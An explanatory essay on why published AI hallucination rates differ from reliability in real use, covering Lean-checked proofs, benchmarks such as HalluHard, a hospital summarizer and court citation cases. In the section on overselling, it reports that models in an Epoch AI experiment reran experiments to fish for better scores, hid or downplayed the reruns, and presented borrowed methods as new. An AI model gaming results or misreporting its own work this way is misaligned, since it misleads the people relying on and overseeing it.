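About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as a tool for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. His examples include the four-color theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem.

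A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small core program checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms or theorems already proved. If a sign error makes a step invalid, the check fails. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how they found it or how confident they sounded.

The checker establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to make sure that the formal statement is the one they meant. "Every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime" is a true theorem, because there are no such numbers, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Real mismatches are harder to spot. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are declared as natural numbers, so someone who transcribes a paper's formula without noticing this may change its meaning. People also have to check whether the code assumes extra axioms.

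Sometimes the Lean code published with a paper never states the paper's main theorem. Xena counted about 38 such cases among 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that dates from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary from partway through. OpenAI said only that the code went with the paper, not that it proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would have wrongly concluded that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

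Xena also mentions a past soundness bug in Lean, and argues that code written by AI needs further tests before anyone relies on it. By mid-November nobody had run those tests systematically on OpenAI's collection. Even so, with a formal proof, a mathematician has to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, instead of verifying fifty pages of argument. Those definitions need care, because a bad one affects every theorem built on it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" but warn that formalizing mathematics badly could do lasting damage.

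### Write-ups that oversell weak results

Most research can't be checked with a tool like Lean. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a new method for training language models. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, which neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen. Each model got 3,000 hours on graphics processors and no internet access.

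Neither Sol's method nor Fable's came close to the human one. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from reruns, the figure was 15%. Fable's method didn't improve performance at all.

The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. When they stopped making progress, both models reran nearly identical experiments so that chance would eventually produce a good score. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level. The records show that both models recognized that this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model in training). In the write-ups, Fable mentioned its reruns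 only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both also described their methods in detail as if they were new, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue in describing their methods this way. A grader that split the write-ups into claims and checked each one might have found a low claim error rate, even if they badly misled a reader. The claim that Fable's method brought an improvement does fit the definition of hallucination, because the evidence didn't support it. Leaving out the reruns is a different fault, which measures that count false statements can't detect. Claude Fable 5 was at the top of the AA-Omniscience index when it was released, but its position there didn't indicate these problems.

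OpenAI has trained its models since GPT-5 to admit that a task is impossible, but this case was less clear-cut because the models had a weak result to report, and the risk was that they would overstate it. Newer models were not obviously better at avoiding this. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training. It had searched the code for the method's name, but it presented the result without mentioning where the idea came from.

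*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found a similar gap between carrying out work and judging it. Agents spent six days on research questions from two unpublished papers. They did all of the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers, and one recurring fault was poor judgment about what is publishable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that neither model, nor any of four others, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own employees on real tasks. A model can fall short of that standard without making anything up.

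### When checking costs less than solving

How much a model's mistakes matter depends largely on the cost of catching them. Suppose doing a job by hand costs D, getting a model's attempt costs g, checking the attempt costs c, and the attempt is right with probability p. If the check is reliable, a person who tries the model first and does the job by hand only when the check fails will spend g + c + (1 − p)D on average. Trying the model first therefore saves money when

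g + c < pD

How reliable a model must be to be worth using depends on how much it costs to check its answers. Suppose a correct answer would save a physicist a day of work worth $800, and the model's attempt costs $3. If the physicist can check the answer in half an hour, at a cost of $50, the model is worth trying as long as it succeeds more than about 7% of the time. If checking takes seven hours and costs $700, the model has to succeed about 88% of the time.

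A success rate of 9% on open mathematics problems can be very valuable because a computer can discard failed formal proofs with almost no effort, and people need to read only the statements whose proofs pass. But when most attempts fail, the check has to be very strict. If 9% of attempts succeed and the check wrongly passes 1 in 20 of the failures, about a third of the accepted results are wrong. If it wrongly passes 1 in 1,000, about 1% are. Software tests are often closer to the 1-in-20 case, and Yu and colleagues cite work in which a stricter set of tests rejected programs that had passed a weaker one.

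The check must also be independent of whatever made the mistake. One of the physics problems called for the smallest possible areas of certain surfaces. Without web access, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3, which come from three different companies, all calculated lengths instead. A physicist who used one of these models to check another's answer might well have taken their agreement as confirmation.

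Checking a research write-up may require rerunning the experiments, so it can take nearly as much work as the research itself. Accurate reporting matters most here because it makes checking easier. If Sol had disclosed its reruns, a reader could have discounted its score in a minute. Instead, Epoch's researchers had to go through the work themselves. In a newsletter by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory similarly say that a confident wrong number in experimental results is worse than honest uncertainty, "because nobody downstream can tell the difference."

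## Why benchmark figures differ from performance in use

A benchmark's hallucination rate applies only to the questions, settings and model version tested, and few people use a chatbot under the same conditions. Developers can therefore be right that benchmark rates are falling, while critics can be right to point to court filings that cite invented cases.

A published hallucination rate can be higher or lower than the rate a given user will see. For its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI chose three sets of prompts on which its models were especially likely to hallucinate. It warns that the results "do not reflect production prevalence" and doesn't give the rate in ordinary use, which is presumably lower. But a test with short questions, maximum reasoning effort and a single exchange can make a model look more reliable than it will be for someone who spends an hour on a long contract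 using the fast setting.

One of the update's safety tests shows how results on a hard test can differ from those in actual use. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 97% for the model it replaced. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in its online experiments. The weakness may be too rare to show up in those experiments, or it may appear only under the kind of pressure the simulated users applied.

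### The mix of questions

Suppose a developer's old model answers 1% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones wrongly. The new model is wrong on only 12% of the hard questions, but still on 1% of the easy ones. If a share h of someone's questions are hard, the overall error rate is:

h × (error rate on hard questions) + (1 − h) × (error rate on easy questions)

| Share of hard questions | Old model's error rate | New model's error rate | Reduction |
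|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.29% | 1.11% | 14% |
| 5% | 2.45% | 1.55% | 37% |
| 20% | 6.8% | 3.2% | 53% |
| 100% | 30% | 12% | 60% |

Even a relative improvement doesn't carry over from one mix of questions to another. A developer could truthfully announce a 60% reduction in errors on a set of hard prompts. But errors would fall by only 37% for a user who asks one hard question in every 20, and someone who almost never asks a hard question would hardly notice the change.

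People also change what they ask. If the new model is good enough that the user who asked 5% hard questions starts asking 20%, their error rate rises from 2.45% to 3.2% after the upgrade, even though the new model is no worse on either kind of question. Both the user's complaint that the new model makes more mistakes and the developer's announcement would be accurate.

### Hard questions that require sources

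Hallucination rates can differ widely between tests. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that OpenAI's GPT-5 models had rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, even without search. On their own test, GPT-5 with reasoning had a rate of 65%.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and programming. One is whether a witness's testimony is admissible in an assault trial. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test has to cite a source for its factual claims, and the grader looks up the source, reading the full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader instead marks the whole response as a hallucination if it contains an invented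 package, import or function.

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 45% | 33% | 34% | 36% |
| Research questions | 84% | 30% | 75% | 53% |
| Medical guidelines | 86% | 29% | 74% | 49% |
| Programming | 26% | 29% | 32% | 16% |
| Average | 60% | 30% | 54% | 38% |

The averages combine shares of claims with shares of responses, because the programming figures count whole responses. They are useful for ranking models, but they don't give the probability that any particular claim or response is wrong.

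The rates also include true claims that cite the wrong source. On the research questions, search reduced Opus's rate of nonexistent or incorrect references from 39% to 7%, but the cited source still didn't support the claim about 30% of the time. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from a link. This matters to a reader who wants to verify an answer, but it doesn't mean that 30% of what Opus wrote was false.

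HalluHard probably overstates the error rate that most people encounter. Half of its research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and the rest of the test also leans toward specialized knowledge. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often abstained when asked about artworks and papers that didn't exist, but tended to make things up about obscure ones that did exist. They suspect that a model has seen just enough about an obscure paper to attempt a guess. If so, a litigator or a specialist physician gets worse answers than the average user, and HalluHard may be closer to their experience than a test built from ordinary conversations. The models in the table are about a year old, so the rates are out of date.

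### Getting easy questions right every time

Small error rates add up over repeated use, just as they do over the claims in a long response. If a model has an independent 99% chance of success on every attempt, the probability that 100 attempts all succeed is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a model answers each question correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a person who asks it 20 questions each working day has about a 37% chance of getting through a week of 100 questions without a wrong answer. An automated process with 100 steps makes as many attempts in one run, and a single mistake may ruin the run, whereas the person loses only one answer.

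In practice, errors tend to cluster. Suppose a model always fails on 1% of questions and always succeeds on the rest. If 100 people each ask a different question 100 times, 99 of them might never see an error while the other gets a wrong answer every time. The model's average accuracy is still 99%.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts to find out how often, and how consistently, models fail on easy questions. Google DeepMind released the test in November 2026. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. Each model answered every prompt six times, without search or other tools. From these answers, they calculated the chance that a model would be right on all 16 attempts if it tried each of the four prompts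 in a group four times.

The last column of the table, calculated from the first, shows what that chance would be if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model | One attempt right | All 16 attempts right | All 16 right if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
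| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

Every model did much better than it would have if its errors had been independent, because they were concentrated on certain prompts. On average, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the other half from prompts it failed only some of the time.

Asking a model the same question again reveals an error only when the answers differ. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra would get at least one of four attempts right on 97.9% of prompts, and all four right on 97.5%. Its answers were almost always right every time or wrong every time, so asking again would expose very few of its errors. At its low setting, the figures were 97.9% and 90.7%. It could solve just as many prompts but was less consistent, so a user who asked twice would sometimes get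 two different answers and know that something was wrong.

In the test covered by Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, the best model failed in roughly one in thirteen groups of easy questions, with 16 chances to fail in each group. For a single question with four attempts, the failure rate is about one in 40. These results are easy to misread, and Rojas gives the one-in-thirteen figure as the share of individual questions that trip up the model.

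Even that figure overstates how often Astra fails on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model on a panel of older models had failed it at least once. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, so someone who only types text should see fewer errors. The prompts also aren't trivial for people. Four people answered the original prompt in each group using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and Kelly and colleagues dropped the groups where fewer than three of the four succeeded. On the remaining groups, people were right 91% of the time, less often than most of the leading models.

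### Search, effort and the model behind the name

Whether a product searches the web can matter more than which model it uses. GPT-5 with reasoning answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory, and Fan and colleagues report that it reached 95% with search. Search can also shrink one model's lead over another. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on questions answered from memory, GPT-5 56% and Claude Opus 4.5 31%. With search, they scored 84%, 78% and 73%, but on a different set of questions, so these figures don't measure how much search adds.

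Effort settings cause a similar mismatch. OpenAI ran the safety tests for its August update at the lowest reasoning settings in use, to reflect "the vast majority of usage", and its capability tests at the highest. Someone who reads the capability results and then uses the default setting may get noticeably less accurate answers. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 2.2% of attempts at its highest setting and 5.1% at its low setting. The failure rate of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 4.4% to 9.1%, but Gemini 4 Neon's stayed at about 3%. Because the effect varies by model, users can't apply a standard correction to figures measured at high effort.

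The benefit of higher effort also depends on the type of question. Gemini 4 Carbon got every attempt right on 97.5% of the groups of mathematical and symbolic prompts at high effort, but only 55.1% at low effort. On prompts about the contents of images, the share fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A user who counts objects in photographs would gain little from waiting for a high-effort answer.

The product may also use a different model from the one the headline figure describes. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August, paying Plus and Pro users got GPT-5.6 Sol, while people on the free plan got GPT-5.6 Luna, which had improved less. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, kept the July versions of both models under the same names. Two people using "GPT-5.6 Sol" in the same week, one in ChatGPT and one in Codex, could therefore have been using different models.

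Developers also retire models and redirect requests for them to other models. Kelly and colleagues left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their main results because, by the time they ran their tests, requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A user may not know which model wrote an answer, as with the requests that Anthropic's Fable models pass to an older model. Redirecting can make answers better or worse, but either way the rate published for the model the user chose no longer applies.

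### Long conversations and documents

In most benchmarks, each question starts a new conversation, so a model's earlier mistakes can't affect its later answers. On the HalluHard questions that required citations, hallucination rates rose over the three turns of the conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own errors, which remain part of the input for each new answer.

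In programming, by contrast, hallucinations became less common in later turns. The conversations tended to begin with broad requests to build something and then narrow to fixing a single function, which gave the model less opportunity to make things up. So a longer conversation isn't always less reliable. HalluHard's simulated user only asked follow-up questions, so the benchmark can't show what happens when a real person notices a mistake and corrects it.

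Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested whether models would invent evidence for a figure that a very long document didn't contain. Claude Opus 4.8 handled 81% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.5 98%, and Claude Fable 5 all of them. Fable ran as an agent, so its perfect score may be partly due to the setup.

Sometimes the model never receives the document. Hetzscholdt wrote in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (October 2026) that file uploads can fail without warning. The user then sees a fluent analysis and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Few benchmarks would detect this, because their creators make sure that every file arrives. OpenAI's tests with missing images are an exception, but OpenAI hasn't said how often uploads fail in ChatGPT.

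### Errors that users do not notice

An error does more harm if the reader doesn't notice it. Invented citations are a good example, because they look real until someone tries to find them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes hallucination to rewards for guessing, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) adds that training on people's preferences rewards answers that look well supported.

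Many of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam were nearly right. A language model that reviewed them classified 40% as off by one or wrong in a single element, and a second model classified 32% that way. Someone who counts 14 keys in a picture might well accept a model's answer of 15 and assume they had miscounted.

How a model words its wrong answers may also affect whether a user catches them. When Anthropic's models gave a wrong answer, they expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of cases, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. The second model's figures were lower but in the same order. A benchmark that scores only the final answer counts all these errors the same. Kelly and colleagues didn't examine how often the models hedged when they were right, and if Anthropic's models hedge just as often on right answers, their hedging doesn't help users find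 the errors.

Better models may also encourage people to check less. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of questions and its user catches 90% of the errors, leaving 1% of answers wrong and undetected. If a new model is wrong on only 2% but its user checks less and catches only 30% of the errors, undetected errors rise to 1.4% of answers. Testing the model alone can't establish whether people check this much less, so that has to be measured in use.

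Some of the evidence about ordinary use also leaves out errors that users don't notice. A model could improve greatly on OpenAI's user-flagged conversations without making fewer of the mistakes that users don't flag.

### Evidence from a hospital system

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarizes a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, who measured errors in Epic IP Insights, a tool used in a seven-hospital system to summarize patients' records. They divided 671 summaries into 40,452 small factual claims, and an automated detector flagged 11.79% of the claims as hallucinations.

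The headline's "twelve percent of time" is misleading because 12% is the error rate per claim, not per summary. The average summary contained about 60 claims, and the detector flagged about seven of them. If the flags were spread fairly evenly, nearly every summary had at least one.

The detector was fairly accurate on the five summaries that physicians also checked, disagreeing with them on only about 9 of 295 claims. If all nine were false alarms and the same pattern held everywhere, the true error rate would be about 9%. If all nine were instead errors the detector missed, it would be about 15%. Five summaries are too few to make either figure precise, but any rate in that range is high for a medical record.

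The tool also drew on an average of only 5.8% of the patient's notes. Hospital notes often repeat one another, so the notes it used may have held much more than 5.8% of the information. Still, a claim error rate doesn't count omissions, and omitting a drug allergy can do more harm than getting a date wrong. When users regenerated a summary, the new version had the same meaning as the old one in only 38% of 385 pairs. Two different summaries can both be accurate, but a clinician who relies on one may miss a fact that appears only in the other.

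Nearly all the clinicians surveyed found the tool easy to use, and 46% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. That share seems alarmingly high given about seven flagged claims per summary, though Yesil Science treats it as a sign of distrust.

This is better evidence about performance in use than a benchmark result, because the errors come from real patients' records and the researchers counted correct claims as well as false ones. But it covers only one product in one hospital system. Yesil Science names the product but not its language model, so readers can't tell from the 12% figure whether a current reasoning model would do better with the same notes.

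### Evidence from questions about public affairs

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* assesses repeated answers to 22 of them, on topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main piece of misinformation associated with the more sensitive questions.

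The chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. People can lose money or rights because of these mistakes, but a typical factual benchmark isn't designed to find them. SimpleQA, according to Fan and colleagues, uses questions whose answers should not change over time. That makes grading easier, but it leaves out questions about current benefit rates or voting rules, where last year's correct answer may now be false.

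The inconsistency in the title also limits what a single test can show. If a chatbot gives the wrong answer on Sunday and the right one on Monday, an evaluator who asks once will record either a failure or a success. But Full Fact's test had only 22 questions, so its results are much better for identifying kinds of error than for estimating how common they are.

### What court cases can and cannot show

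The best-known examples of harm from hallucination come from courts. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, a court ordered more than $110,000 in sanctions over filings that cited 15 nonexistent cases and included eight invented quotations.

An eightfold increase in cases doesn't mean that models became eight times less reliable. If lawyers used AI for eight times as many filings, the number of cases would rise that much with no change in the models. It would also rise if judges and opposing lawyers checked citations more often. To estimate a rate, one would need to know how many filings relied on AI and what share of the bad ones someone caught:

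rate per AI-assisted filing = cases found / (AI-assisted filings × share of bad filings caught)

Suppose courts catch half of all filings with invented citations. The tracker's 1,598 cases would then imply that 3.2% of AI-assisted filings contained them if lawyers used AI in 100,000 filings, or 0.03% if they used it in 10 million. Nobody seems to know which total is closer. The tracker also counts a filing once, whether it contains one invented citation or 15.

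The court cases also don't show how reliable current models are. A lawyer who admits to using AI doesn't have to say which model it was or whether it could search, so it may have been a free chatbot or a specialized legal product. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* cites an earlier finding that commercial legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieved documents. Cases take time, so a ruling in 2026 may concern a filing from 2025 and a model that was already old by then.

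The cases show that trained professionals with a duty to check and a lot to lose still submit invented citations. So it isn't safe to assume that users will catch errors, even when checking only requires looking up the cited case.

### Whether the newest models still invent references

There is good evidence that invented references have become much rarer in the newest models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One was a 2023 finding that 55% of the citations in short literature reviews written by ChatGPT were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, though some other models still invented them.

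Queen and Zou class 22 of the 50 findings as expired, including the one about fake citations. A finding expires when the trend across models falls to a fifth of the original effect or less. For fake citations, the threshold would be about 11%, so the label alone doesn't mean the problem has disappeared. Their direct results for the two recent models are more convincing.

Other kinds of hallucination have been more persistent. Queen and Zou found that invented software packages and false answers in specialized fields had become less common but had not disappeared. This fits HalluHard, where models had the most trouble with obscure material. A model writing a literature review can also choose to cite famous papers, but a lawyer who needs a precedent for an unusual argument doesn't have that choice. Even when a reference exists, it may not support the claim attached to it, which is the more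 common failure in HalluHard.

Data on published papers seem at first to contradict the Stanford result. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the rate of fabricated references in biomedical papers has risen more than twelvefold since 2023. Because this is a rate, unlike the number of court cases, growth in the number of papers can't explain the increase.

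But both results can be true, since a model can be much safer for each user while the literature as a whole gets worse. The share of fake references in the literature depends on how many references come from AI, how often the AI invents one, and how often the writer or an editor catches it. If models became five times less likely to invent a reference while scientists took 60 times as many references from them, the share of fakes would still rise twelvefold. Some scientists also use older or weaker models, and months pass between writing a paper and publishing it.

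### What a developer would have to publish

A developer could make its claims much more useful by testing a random sample of real conversations, with personal information removed, instead of selecting difficult ones. To measure an error rate of about 2% to within half a percentage point, it would need to grade roughly 3,000 responses, which a large company can easily afford. OpenAI already measures how some of its models behave in real conversations to check the accuracy of its simulations.

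An overall average hallucination rate would hide differences between users. To show them, the developer would have to publish separate rates for different kinds of use, such as medical questions, programming and summaries of uploaded files. A physician and a student could then each weight those rates by their own mix of questions to estimate how often they would encounter hallucinations. Each rate would need a sample of a few thousand responses, and rare kinds of use might need oversampling.

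The developer would have to report each of these rates with the exact model version, the effort setting, whether search was on, and the share of traffic that runs under those conditions. If 90% of users get the fast setting, a rate measured on the slow one is of little use to them. The developer should count wrong answers, abstentions and serious omissions separately, and report errors for later turns as well as the first. Repeating some of the prompts would show whether a user can expose errors by asking again. Subject experts would need to check part of the grading, particularly because Queen and Zou found that language models acting as judges favor their own output more strongly than before.

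The developer would have to measure the rates again each time it changed the model. Outsiders could check some of the results by asking their own questions through ordinary accounts, as Full Fact does, but only the developer can see what everyone else asks. A hospital or law firm that can't wait for such figures can test the product on a few hundred of its own past cases where it already knows the answers.
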